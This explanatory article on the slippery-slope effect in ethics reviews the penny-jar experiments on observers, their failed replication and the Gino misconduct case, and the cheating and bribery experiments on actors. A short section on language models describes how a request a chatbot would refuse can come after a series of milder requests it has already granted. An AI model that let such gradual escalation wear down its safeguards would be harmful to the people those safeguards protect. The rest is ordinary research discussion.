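# Slippery slopes and the failure to notice gradually escalating unethical behavior

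## What it means to miss wrongdoing that grows by small steps

The slippery-slope effect is the claim that people more readily commit or accept wrongdoing that grows by small steps than wrongdoing that happens in one jump. It belongs to behavioral ethics, the social science of how people actually make and judge moral choices. The standard illustration comes from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009).

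Gino and Bazerman compared two versions of a hypothetical audit. In both, an accountant audits a large corporation with a strong reputation, which gets on well with the accounting firm and pays it tens of millions of dollars a year. In the first version, the accountant approves three years of clean financial statements, and then in the fourth year the corporation suddenly stretches the law and in some areas breaks it. In the second version, only the first year is clean. In year two the corporation stretches the law in a few places without appearing to break it. In year three it goes a bit further, and some of its accounting decisions possibly violate federal standards. By year four its accounts are the same as in the first version. Gino and Bazerman believed that the accountant in the second version would be much less likely to refuse to sign.

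Nothing about year four justifies that difference. By signing, the accountant certifies that these accounts meet government regulations, and the regulations have not changed. If the client's history matters at all, it should make an auditor more suspicious of a client that has pushed the rules for two years running than of one with three clean years. So if the prediction is right, the accountant who signs after the slow slide is making a mistake.

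### Three claims that sound like one

People who talk about slippery slopes in ethics often run together three claims:

1. **Actors go further by steps.** The actor is the person who commits the wrong. The claim is that someone who would turn down a serious fraud if it came up today will commit it after a run of smaller ones.
2. **Observers accept more by steps.** The observer is the person who could notice or report the wrong. The claim is that an observer will let the serious fraud pass more often if smaller ones led up to it.
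3. **Observers accept more because they do not notice.** This is an explanation of the observer's leniency: the slow change slips past, so the observer never gets as far as deciding to tolerate it.

The auditor story is about an observer, so it leaves open whether the corporation's managers needed the intermediate years to work up to what they did in year four or would have done it without them. The story is also compatible with an accountant who noticed everything. An accountant can know exactly how a client is getting worse each year and still find each new signature easier to give than if it were the first bad one.

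Gino and Bazerman (2009) distinguished accepting misconduct from failing to notice it. They hypothesized that people accept others' unethical behavior more when it develops gradually, and separately that this is partly because biases stop observers from noticing the erosion. The word "partly" is important but tends to be overlooked. In their review *Behavioral Ethics*, Bazerman and Gino (2012) wrote that people are more likely to "ignore" misconduct that worsens slowly, but people can ignore something whether or not they have seen it. The boiling frog comparison, which also appears in the 2009 paper, is more misleading because the frog in the folk tale dies without ever sensing the water warming, so using it assumes that people fail to notice.

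The evidence for the 2009 paper's claims is now weak. In its experiments, observers judged estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, and the results showed the predicted gap. But in February 2025 Bazerman wrote that a direct replication (the same study run again with the same method) had not confirmed the result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors account for the data in their joint papers. The distinctions are still the right ones to start from, even if the data prove unreliable.

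### Why the comparison needs two groups

Scandals are weak evidence that people miss wrongdoing because it grows by small steps. People who reconstruct almost any large corporate fraud, such as Enron, will find small beginnings, but the frauds that become famous are the ones that lasted long enough to grow. There is no scandal to study when an auditor objects in year two, or when a company tries the whole fraud at once and is caught within a month. A collection of scandals will therefore include many gradual frauds even if gradual wrongdoing is no harder to notice. Nor can anyone rerun the history to see what the same auditor would have done if the year-four accounts had arrived after three clean years. Real frauds that developed slowly also differ from sudden ones in size, in how unclear the rules were, and in who was involved.

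An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to a gradual condition, where behavior escalates in steps to a final act, or an abrupt condition, where the same act occurs all at once. Because assignment is random and the final act is identical, any difference in people's responses to it has to come from how the act was reached.

In the penny-jar experiment, participants looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the gradual condition, they rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Only rounds 11 to 16 allow a direct comparison of the two groups' approvals, because in those rounds both groups saw identical inflated estimates.

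The same logic applies to actors, but the final act must be one the participant can commit. Köbis and colleagues used a bribery game, which the Association for Psychological Science described in *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. On the gradual path, a player could invite a public official to a banquet, which secured an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds, and could then extend the advantage to all of them by inviting the official on vacation. On the abrupt path, the player could offer the severe bribe directly. Both paths cost the same overall, so players had no financial reason to prefer the gradual one. Players bribed more often when they had the abrupt option, the reverse of what the actor claim predicts. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) gives the claim some support. It reports six experiments in which repeated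 transgressions could turn into continuous dishonesty, and it lists gradual change among the contributing factors. But the experiments measured whether people slid into cheating all the time, not whether people commit one particular serious act more readily by steps.

Results about actors, whatever they turn out to be, do not transfer to observers. An actor on a slippery slope has to do something new and worse each time, and may feel tempted or afraid of getting caught, while an observer only has to approve again.

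In the two-group design, people in the gradual condition see wrongdoing grow slowly, but they also see more of it in total, and if they are approvers, they have already approved some of it. An accountant who signed in year three cannot easily object in year four without calling the earlier signature into question. A difference between the groups therefore shows that the path matters, but not that the small size of the steps is the reason. Testing that would require at least one more group, such as observers who see a constant, middling level of wrongdoing until the final act, or observers who watch the steps without having to approve them.

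### What it would take to show that people do not notice

Counting approvals can support the claim that observers accept more wrongdoing when it grows by small steps. It cannot show that they fail to notice the wrongdoing, because accountants who noticed it might also sign the year-four accounts.

An accountant might sign accounts that have become illegal by small steps for any of three reasons. The first accountant hasn't noticed the changes and couldn't say what is different from year one, but would probably refuse to sign after seeing the two sets of accounts side by side. The second has noticed every change and thinks of them as aggressive but normal practice. Comparing the accounts wouldn't help this person, but a reminder of what the law requires might. The third knows that the accounts are illegal and signs to keep the client, so the remedy is to change the fees or the penalties. The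 experiments allow a fourth possibility. Someone who sees a series of rising estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, with no feedback on the true amount, may come to believe that the jar holds more than $10. This person has misjudged the amount without lowering any moral standard.

Research on whistle-blowing, as Gino and Bazerman describe it, had mostly assumed that both the people who report wrongdoing and the people who stay quiet have noticed it and find it unacceptable. The two groups differ in how they weigh the drawbacks of speaking up. Gino and Bazerman argued that this leaves out people who don't notice the wrongdoing. They drew an analogy with research on vision, in which people often miss gradual changes that happen right in front of them, and suggested that people miss gradual changes in conduct in a similar way. The analogy is limited, because viewers of a changing picture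 earn no fees from it and don't have to decide whether the change is wrong.

To show convincingly that people fail to notice wrongdoing that grows by small steps, researchers would need to remove observers' reasons for looking the other way, or better, pay them to catch inflated figures, so that deliberate tolerance is no longer a plausible explanation. They would also need to ask observers what they saw before telling them what to look for, and to ask separately whether they saw a change and whether they thought it was wrong. Gino and Bazerman conceded that their studies could not clearly distinguish a failure to notice a shift from a failure to interpret it as unethical.

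The suspicion that small steps go unnoticed is very old. In a passage of Plato's *Phaedrus* quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments in History*, Socrates says that a person who shifts from one thing to its opposite is more likely to escape detection by taking small steps than large ones. Socrates has in mind a deceiver who takes small steps on purpose. The corporation in the auditor story might be drifting without any plan, but the two look alike to the accountant.

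### Bounded ethicality

The claim that people fail to notice gradually escalating wrongdoing rests on the broader idea of bounded ethicality, the ordinary limits on people's ability to see the ethical side of a choice. Because of these limits, people act in ways they would condemn if they stopped to reflect. In plain dishonesty, by contrast, the person knows the act is wrong and does it anyway.

Bazerman and Gino give the example of a person who sells investments. For years one fund has beaten the market with very little risk, its manager is well respected, and the customers are delighted. They ask whether ethics comes to mind when the seller recommends the fund. They then reveal that finance experts had argued that nobody can beat the market by so much with so little volatility, that regulators had received repeated warnings, and that the manager was Bernard Madoff, whose fund was a Ponzi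 scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. They think that some of the firms selling the fund were crooks, and that many others saw recommending it as an investment decision and never considered whether it was ethical. They offer no measurement to support this second claim.

The Madoff case did not involve gradual escalation. The returns were steady, and that steadiness should have worried people. Bounded ethicality is thus a broader idea than the slippery-slope effect. The same review counts taking too much credit for group work and unthinking favoritism toward one's own group among its forms. People could be ethically bounded even if small steps made no difference to anyone, but the claim that people miss gradual wrongdoing requires them to be ethically bounded in at least this one way.

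The phrase "if they stopped to reflect" is the weak point in the definition of bounded ethicality. The accountant would very likely condemn the full four-year sequence if shown it, but so would an accountant who had known all along and preferred not to say so. Bounded ethicality and embarrassment both predict condemnation afterwards.

### The slippery-slope argument is a different thing

People who make slippery slope arguments about policy oppose allowing A because they think it will lead to B. The law professor Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A that you might find appealing materially increases the probability that others will bring about a decision B that you oppose. The philosopher LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, explains what this implies for ethics. In such an argument, the first step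 is wrong only because it probably leads to something that is wrong in itself. If people could stop after the first step, they would have done nothing very bad.

A slippery slope argument is a forecast about decisions, and it can come true without anyone missing anything. Volokh's running example is the worry that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation, and he lists half a dozen ways it might. Registration might change attitudes toward gun ownership, or it might be a change so small that busy people reasonably ignore it. In those two cases people would be thinking somewhat like the auditor. But registration might also give one political side momentum, or shrink the number of gun owners who vote. It might make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know which houses to search, and it might give the police legal grounds to search them. Volokh finds only the last two fairly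 plausible in this case, and in both of them everyone can see what is happening.

The behavioral claim takes the final act as given and concerns whether people respond to it differently when it is reached by small steps. It also usually concerns the same person throughout, such as an accountant who signs in year two and again in year four, whereas Volokh's worry is about what other voters and judges will do. So evidence about auditors would not by itself show that gun registration leads to confiscation, nor would a convincing case about registration show whether auditors notice gradual wrongdoing.

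### People expect the slope

Ordinary people seem to believe that moral decline happens by steps, at least in people who act immorally. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, had participants read about a man who finds another car parked too close to his and either punctures its tires with a screwdriver or drives off angry. Participants who read about the punctured tires rated him as more immoral in the future than in the past, a small-to-medium effect (d = 0.42). Those who read that he drove away expected no change. In another study, participants chose among possible futures for someone who had done something like a minor theft. If the person felt no regret, the most common choice was further immoral acts of increasing severity, and punishment on its own did not significantly alter that. If the person felt regret, participants most often expected the bad behavior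 to stop or nearly stop.

Anderson and colleagues also call their finding a slippery slope effect, but they measured an expectation and do not claim that it is accurate. This expectation may help explain why the research on gradual misconduct sounded so convincing when it appeared.

If people expect one bad act to lead to worse ones, they should be on guard after the first, and the auditor should look harder at the client in year three. It is odd, then, that people miss gradual escalation. This is probably because the participants in these vignettes were told outright that a man had punctured a stranger's tires, while no one tells the auditor that the client has done something wrong. In year two the corporation has stretched the law without appearing to break it, and people can't expect worse to follow from a first step until they recognize it as wrong.

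### Language models

The same question arises for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. A chat model normally has no memory between replies, so the software resends the earlier messages each time the model has to answer. A request that the model would refuse as an opening message can come after a long run of slightly milder requests that it has already granted, all of which are in the text it receives.

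## The penny-jar experiments on watchdogs and their failed replication

In each of Gino and Bazerman's four penny-jar experiments, people approved a $14 estimate more often when the estimates had risen to it gradually than when they had jumped to it. How to interpret this difference depends a good deal on what the approvers could earn, which changed from one experiment to the next.

### How Study 1 worked

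Seventy-six people, most of them students, came to a university computer lab in the northeastern United States. Gino and Bazerman first showed them three practice jars holding $9.75, $10.50 and $11.25 and told them the true amounts, to reduce people's tendency to underestimate the money in a jar. Three phases of 16 rounds followed, with a different photograph in each round and no feedback until the end.

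In Phase 1 the participants guessed what each jar held. They earned 8% of a guess if an approver accepted it, so, like the client, they gained from a high number. In Phases 2 and 3 they became approvers. An estimate appeared under each photograph, and to accept it they had to press a button marked "SIGN", which signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was accurate to within 10%. The Phase 3 estimates came from other participants. The Phase 2 estimates came from the experimenters and were the only difference between the two conditions. Participants knew that an estimate might come from either source but not which, so Gino and Bazerman could plant estimates without lying.

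Each condition had 38 randomly assigned people. The jar always held within a few cents of $10, so the highest estimate anyone could honestly sign was about $11. In the gradual condition, the estimate first passed that limit in round 4, when it rose from $10.84 to $11.21. By round 11, when the abrupt group saw its first $14 estimate, the gradual group had already seen seven estimates over the limit.

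An approver earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for rejecting one. The computer checked the estimate in a random tenth of cases, and an approver who had accepted one more than 10% off lost $5. Gino and Bazerman meant this to resemble the incentives of an auditor, who makes money by pleasing the client and faces a large penalty if caught.

Signing a $14 estimate earned the approver 56 cents, and a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 costs 50 cents on average. An approver who was certain that the estimate was inflated therefore roughly broke even by signing it, and one who thought there was a 50% chance of inflation came out about 31 cents ahead on average. Someone who cared only about the money and didn't mind risk would have signed everything, whether or not they had noticed any inflation.

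### What Study 1 found

Over rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%, an average of 3.11 and 1.45 out of six per person. This difference is large for a psychology experiment (d = 0.86). In round 11 alone, ten people (26%) in the gradual group approved the estimate, compared with one (3%) in the abrupt group. People who had guessed high in Phase 1 also approved more estimates in Phase 2, but the gap between the groups remained after Gino and Bazerman adjusted for that.

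The abrupt group's approvals rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may have adapted to the inflated estimates and gone along with them, or may have started to doubt their own first judgment as they kept seeing the same high figure.

The gradual group's approvals also rose sharply, from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, and this is harder to explain. The abrupt group had a shock in round 11, so a low figure there is natural. For the gradual group, round 11 was just another step of about 40 cents. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have rewarded estimators for crossing the line by only a little, or become less sensitive to repeated violations. Neither idea explains why approvals more than doubled in round 12, after seven rounds of inflated estimates. The estimate stopped rising in round 12, so perhaps the gradual group was reacting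 to the rises themselves, in which case it had noticed them. Approval rates for rounds 1 to 10 would help to settle this, but Gino and Bazerman report them only from round 11 on.

Gino and Bazerman also checked whether people see an inflated estimate as an ethical matter. They had 36 other people look at the photographs from the main study, each with an estimate under it, and rate how accurate, acceptable, appropriate and ethical the estimate was. The less accurate people thought an estimate was, the less ethical they rated it (a correlation of 0.43). But the raters were told that the estimators had been paid for accuracy. Someone paid for accuracy who says $14 has made a mistake and cheated nobody, so it isn't clear what the raters meant by calling the estimate unethical. In the main experiment, higher estimates earned more, which would make inflation look like cheating. The raters also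 judged the estimates, not the act of signing them.

### Did the approvers believe the estimates?

Study 1 did not show whether the people who signed believed the jar held about $14, so Study 2 tested this with 74 people. Participants approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds as before, then guessed the amounts themselves in rounds 13 to 16, earning 8% of any guess within 10% of the true amount. The gradual group again approved more often in rounds 11 and 12 (43% against 12%). Its later guesses were also higher, averaging $11.14 against $10.23 in the abrupt group.

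The slow climb seems to have moved people's beliefs about the jar's contents by about a dollar, which is too little to justify most of the signatures. To sign a $14 estimate honestly, a person has to think the jar holds at least about $12.70. In round 12, 59% of the gradual group signed. In round 13, the same people's guesses averaged $11.38 with a standard deviation of $1.70. If those guesses followed a bell curve, only about one person in five put the jar at $12.70 or more. The rest of the signers were accepting a number they did not believe, or gambling on it.

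Even the one-dollar shift may overstate what people believed. Someone sure that the jar held $10 could earn 80 cents by guessing $10 and about 88 cents by guessing $11, so the payment rewarded guessing high. Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that the gradual group may simply have thought it could get away with more. They expected Studies 3 and 4 to rule this out, but participants in those studies did not go back to guessing after the estimates had climbed, so those studies offer only indirect evidence.

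Study 2 also contains a statistical slip. For the approval gap, Gino and Bazerman report a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far a difference exceeds what chance would produce) of 24.10 on 200 observations, but 74 people deciding twice each makes 148 observations. Entering 43% and 12% as 43 out of 100 people in one group and 12 out of 100 in the other gives exactly 24.10. With 148 observations the statistic is about 18, which is still highly significant, so the slip doesn't change the result.

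### Taking the money away

The simplest explanation for the first two studies is that approvers signed off for the money and the gradual increase gave them some excuse. Study 3 tested this with 148 people. Half received the usual payments, and the other half received $10 on top of the show-up fee whatever they did.

With payments, the gradual group approved 56% of the estimates and the abrupt group 32%; with the flat fee, they approved 31% and 16%. Payments and a gradual rise to $14 each roughly doubled the number of approvals. The gap between the groups was somewhat smaller with the flat fee, but the difference between the two gaps was well within what chance would produce. Money therefore explains some of the approvals but not all of the gap. This does not show that people failed to notice, because a person with nothing at stake can also approve an estimate they know is wrong. They may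 not care, or may not want to be difficult.

Gino and Bazerman added two measures of awareness. After the approval rounds, participants completed 12 word stems, each of which could become either a word about unethical behavior or an unrelated one. For example, "FR___" could become "fraud" or "fruit". If the jump to $14 had made people think about cheating and the slow climb had not, the abrupt group should have produced more words about unethical behavior. It did, averaging 1.34 against the gradual group's 0.96. The second measure was decision time, which averaged 5.63 seconds in the gradual group and 7.38 in the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual group was judging more automatically. People who produced more words about unethical behavior also tended to take slightly longer (a correlation of 0.18).

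Both results are consistent with the gradual group not noticing the inflation, but other explanations fit equally well. A sudden jump is surprising, and surprise could bring cheating to mind and slow people down even if everyone in the gradual group had seen what was going on. An approver who decided in round 6 to sign whatever came up would also be fast in round 12. The difference in words is about a third of a word per person. No group saw honest estimates throughout, so there is no way to tell whether the gradual group was thinking about cheating less than usual, as much as usual, or more than usual but less than the abrupt group.

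### Paying people to catch the inflation

Study 4 is the strongest evidence in the paper that people fail to notice gradual inflation. The 65 participants earned $1 each time they correctly judged whether an estimate was within 10% of the truth. Approving a $14 estimate now cost them a dollar, so they had no financial reason to ignore the inflation. The gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, compared with 3% for the abrupt group.

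| Study | People | What earned an approver money | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Signing, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11–12 only) | 74 | Signing, with a risk of a penalty | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with payments | 73 | Signing, with a risk of a penalty | 56% | 32% |
| 3, flat fee | 75 | Nothing beyond the fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging the estimate correctly | 19% | 3% |

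The approvals in Studies 1 and 2 and in the paid half of Study 3 show only that people accept more when the inflation grows gradually. The flat-fee half of Study 3 removes one motive for accepting it. Study 4 reverses that motive by paying people to catch inflation, and the gap is still 16 points, compared with 28 in Study 1. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people at different universities, but it suggests that a good part of the original gap came from people who could have caught the inflation if they had been paid to.

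The Study 4 result rests on very few people. The gradual group had 32 members, and between four and eight of them signed in each round. Study 4 also took the ethics out of the task by testing how well participants could judge a pile of coins. An auditor who misses a fraud has usually done something more complicated than misjudge an amount.

The abrupt group in Study 4 never approved more than 6% in any round, although it saw the same high figure six times in a row. Gino and Bazerman had suggested that the abrupt group's approvals rose in Study 1 either because repetition made people sincerely doubt their first judgment or because people were going along. If the cause had been sincere doubt, some of it should have appeared in Study 4 too. It mostly didn't, so the rise in Study 1 looks more like going along. However, participants in Study 4 earned money for accuracy, which probably also made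 them look harder.

### The replication and the missing data

The discussion above assumes the data are genuine. Six of Gino's co-authors, including Bazerman, created Many Co-Authors, the website on which he withdrew his support for the paper. They listed 138 of her published papers and emailed 143 co-authors. For each study, they asked whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data, whether the co-author had ever had access to the raw data, and whether the co-author still had what was needed to reproduce the published results. They left readers and journals to interpret the answers.

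Bazerman, Gino's only co-author on the 2009 paper, was the only one of the two to respond to Many Co-Authors. He reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he does not have the data to reproduce the results. So neither he nor anyone relying on him for the data can check the original numbers. That shared involvement also means the four studies are not independent evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

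In his February 2025 message about the failed replication, Bazerman said that it covered "a representative study" from the paper. He did not say which of the four studies it was, how many people took part, or how large a difference the replicators found. He referred readers to a separate report for the details, but searches have not found it.

This replication is easy to confuse with another. On the same day, Bazerman posted a nearly identical message on Many Co-Authors about a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu, and the report of that replication is public. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, by Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, tested whether observers judge the ethics of a decision by how it happened to turn out. Its main preregistered analysis (planned in advance) did not find the original result. The study did not concern gradual change,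 so its numbers can't be used in place of the missing ones from the penny-jar replication.

The Many Co-Authors page on the 2009 paper mentions no retraction, but the site records who holds the data and doesn't systematically track retractions. Anyone planning to cite the paper should check its status with the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

### The case against Gino

Bazerman's message came during a much larger dispute about Gino's work. In the fall of 2021, the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, sent Harvard Business School a report on four studies. They began publishing their evidence on June 17, 2023, with *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, in which they wrote that they had found evidence of fraud in papers spanning more than a decade. The four papers covered in the series did not include the penny-jar paper.

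Harvard had by then finished an 18-month investigation. According to Behavioral Scientist's 2023 article *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research*, a committee of three senior business school professors concluded that research misconduct had occurred, and the dean accepted its findings. In June 2023 Harvard placed Gino on unpaid leave and asked for the four papers to be retracted.

In August 2023 Gino wrote that she had "never, ever falsified data or engaged in research misconduct of any kind" and announced a $25 million lawsuit against Harvard, the dean and the three bloggers. She claimed that the bloggers had defamed her and that Harvard had not followed its own procedures. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. According to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025), she was the first faculty member in the university's history to lose tenure.

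Harvard's findings concern other papers and do not establish that anyone tampered with the penny-jar data, but they remove a reason for trusting those data. Readers normally rely on the honesty of whoever collected the numbers. A university committee has found misconduct in studies by one of the two people who could vouch for these numbers, and the other says he never saw the raw data.

### What a failed replication shows

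In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers, and the rate was about the same for psychology papers as for the rest. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

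So it is not very surprising that the penny-jar result failed to replicate, and Tyner and colleagues warn against concluding from a single failure that the original claim was wrong. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or because its sample or setting differed in a way nobody thought important.

How much this failed replication counts against the effect depends on the size of the effect. If Study 1's effect (d = 0.86) were real, a replication with the same number of people would get a significant result about 96 times in 100. Someone who had given the effect a 50% chance of being real should lower that to about one in 25 after a failure. If Bazerman's team reran Study 1 or something close to it, with at least as many people, then an effect as large as the one in the paper is very unlikely.

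A small effect would be harder to detect. The median correlation that Tyner and colleagues found in their replications corresponds to a d of about 0.2. An experiment with 76 people would miss an effect of that size about seven times in eight, while one with 800 people would find it about four times in five. Because the replication's sample size is missing, nobody can say whether its result counts against a slight tendency to approve gradual inflation or only against the large one that made the paper well known.

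A failed replication also doesn't show that anyone made up data. In another paper, published in 2012, Gino, Bazerman and three colleagues reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the beginning instead of at the end. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, who included all five of the original researchers, found no such effect in five related experiments and then failed to replicate one of the original experiments directly (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). These results made the claim doubtful, but the evidence of fraud came later, when Data Colada examined the original data files. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

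In *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025), Ziani describes how, as a doctoral student, she reran a 2014 study from the case with the original materials. She failed to get the result, and she found serious anomalies when she compared her data with the original data. Two members of her dissertation committee refused to sign off until she removed her criticism. Nobody can make the same comparison for the penny-jar experiments unless their original data turn up.

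Tyner and colleagues also caution that a result can replicate and still not mean what the original researchers think it means. If the penny-jar replication had succeeded, it would have supported the claim that observers accept more when wrongdoing grows slowly. The further claim that they don't notice would still have rested on a few word stems, some response times and the four to eight people per round who signed in Study 4.

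## Whether wrongdoers themselves go further by small steps

Bernard Madoff told Vanity Fair that a fraud like his starts with taking a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. "You get comfortable with that, and before you know it, it snowballs," he said, in a remark quoted at the start of the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Confessions like this are weak evidence, because someone who has done something terrible has good reason to describe it as a gradual drift. Experiments that measure people's own behavior avoid that problem, but the two main papers report opposite results. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found more cheating when the temptation grew by steps. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found more severe bribery when the chance came all at once.

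### More cheating when the temptation grew slowly

In one of Welsh's four experiments, 73 college students solved math problems over three rounds. In each problem, they had to find the two numbers in a grid that added up to 10. Students checked their own answers, paid themselves from an envelope of cash, threw their worksheets away and left. Without their knowledge, a coded number linked each worksheet to its answer sheet, so the researchers could compare what students claimed with what they had solved. The three groups differed only in how much students earned for each solved problem.

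| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Every group faced the same temptation in round 3. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the other two groups.

This design is better than that of the penny-jar experiments because it includes a constant group, whose members could cheat for full pay from the start. If practice at cheating were enough to make people cheat more, they should have cheated at least as much as the gradual group. They cheated less, which suggests that the growth of the temptation mattered. But the study had only 73 students across three groups, and small studies that get published tend to overstate their effects.

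Welsh and colleagues explained the result by moral disengagement, which means justifying a wrong to oneself so that it no longer conflicts with one's standards. A small lie for 25 cents is easy to excuse, and the same excuse can be reused when the lie is worth $2.50. They tested this in another experiment, in which 92 people judged over 50 rounds which side of a picture held more dots. The gradual group got more frequent chances to cheat as the task went on, while the abrupt group got them only in the last five rounds. Just before those five rounds, participants rated excuses such as "Selecting the side with fewer dots is okay as long as you tried". The gradual group endorsed the excuses more, and people who endorsed them cheated more.

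The timing of that questionnaire is a problem. Reeck and Ariely reanalyzed the data and found 15 people who gave the better-paid answer in each of the last five rounds. All 15 had started their unbroken run of better-paid answers by round 42, before anyone asked them about excuses. Some of the early answers in those runs may have been honest, but the excuses could as easily be a result of cheating already under way as a cause of it.

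In a further test, Welsh and colleagues found that the gradual increase led to less cheating when they first put participants in a vigilant mindset. To do this, they had participants complete words such as "secure" and "vigilance", write down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid, and describe how they would avoid it.

This remedy should be treated with some caution because a similar one has failed. In a well-known 2008 experiment that used the same kind of number problems, people who first listed the Ten Commandments cheated less. Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018) reports that 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result. The vigilance exercise may still work, since it involves thinking about bad outcomes rather than commandments, but the evidence for it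 comes from one team.

### More bribery when the chance came at once

Köbis and colleagues had participants play an auction game as the head of a construction company, bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract with a budget of $50,000 in each of five rounds. The higher bid won, and the contract was split if the bids were equal. Players could bribe the official who awarded it, and those who did won the whole contract in a tie.

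The bribe was valuable because ties were likely. In *Who Doesn't?*, an earlier paper that used the same kind of game, each player gets 50 credits a round, keeps whatever they don't bid, and competes for a prize of 120. If both bid everything, they split the prize and end the round with 60 each. If one of them has bribed the official, the briber ends with 120 and the rival with nothing.

The bribe was a private vacation, which players could offer either straight away or after a banquet that gave a smaller advantage. Accounts differ on the size of the banquet's advantage. The Association for Psychological Science puts it at a quarter of later rounds, while *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article that Köbis co-wrote with his colleague Van Lange, puts it at half of later ties.

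In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition, according to the paper as quoted by Jacobs in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so this does not mean that 4.82 times as many people offered the vacation. For example, if 20% of the gradual group had offered it, the same odds ratio would mean that about 55% of the abrupt group did.

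Three more experiments showed the same pattern. One ran online with a larger sample and added a condition in which the second corrupt act was milder than the first. Another paid players real money in proportion to their winning bids. The last raised the stakes and replaced the computer-controlled players with people, so that a bribe harmed a real rival. Players in all four experiments rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so a failure to see anything wrong does not explain why the abrupt group went straight to severe bribery.

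Players' moral ratings did not explain the gap. Köbis and colleagues suggested that one severe act is easier to justify than two acts in a row, because each bribe threatens the player's view of themselves as a decent person. Someone who bribes once can call it an exception. Another possibility, raised in Scientific American, is that a golden opportunity makes people feel they are finally getting what they deserve. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

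### Two steps are also two chances to refuse

Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. Suppose people have a 60% chance of choosing each corrupt option, whatever they chose before. If they can offer the vacation directly, 60% do. If they have to offer the banquet first, 60% do that, and 60% of those go on to offer the vacation. Only 36% then offer the vacation, even though no one has become more honest.

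Köbis and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.82 between the abrupt and gradual groups. If a share p of people accepts each step, p of the abrupt group and p² of the gradual group commit the severe act, which gives an odds ratio of 1 + 1/p. With p at 60%, that is about 2.7. To get 4.82 from this arithmetic alone, p would have to be about 26%, with only 7% of the gradual group committing the severe act. If more than 26% of the abrupt group committed it in the first experiment, something about the gradual path must have discouraged people.

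The answers would not be independent. People who accept a banquet are probably more corruptible than average, so more than 60% of them should take the next step. If the same 60% of people would say yes to everything, all of them would reach the vacation, and the extra step would not reduce their number. Differences between people therefore make the loss from an extra step smaller than the calculation suggests, which makes the size of the gap more surprising.

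The same arithmetic shows what a slippery slope needs to work. If 30% of people would commit a serious fraud outright but 80% would commit a trivial one, the gradual path produces more serious fraud when more than three in eight of those who take the trivial step go on to the serious one. That seems quite possible when the small step is easy and makes the big one easier. It is much less plausible when there are many steps and each one is a real decision. If 90% of people accept each of ten steps independently, only about 35% finish.

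How often people meet each kind of temptation also matters. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees got a golden opportunity and 60% of them took it, there would be 30 serious offenders. If all 1,000 met a small temptation that could grow, and 36% followed it to the end, there would be 360. Most serious wrongdoing could therefore happen by small steps even if a golden opportunity is more tempting to those who get one. Neither paper measured how common the two situations are outside the laboratory.

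### Why the two papers disagree

In Welsh's math task, the pay for cheating grew, but the act of claiming to have solved an unsolved problem stayed the same. In the auction, the act itself got worse, from a banquet to a vacation. A person can tell a slightly more profitable lie without thinking of it as a new kind of lie, but the move from a dinner to a private trip is hard to miss.

The two studies also treated refusal differently. In Welsh and colleagues' study, a student who was honest in round 1 could still cheat in round 3. In Köbis and colleagues' auction, the vacation was an upgrade to the banquet, so a player who turned down the banquet apparently could not go on to the vacation. Welsh and colleagues therefore measured how people respond to a final temptation that everyone faces, while Köbis and colleagues measured how many people reach the final act.

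The experiments also differ in who gets hurt. The students took the researchers' cash from an envelope, and it is easy to think of researchers as an institution that won't miss a few dollars. In the auction the loser was a named competitor, and in the last experiment a real person. But the students thought they were breaking the rules in secret, while the auction openly offered bribery as a move. It isn't obvious which of these differences should make a second step harder.

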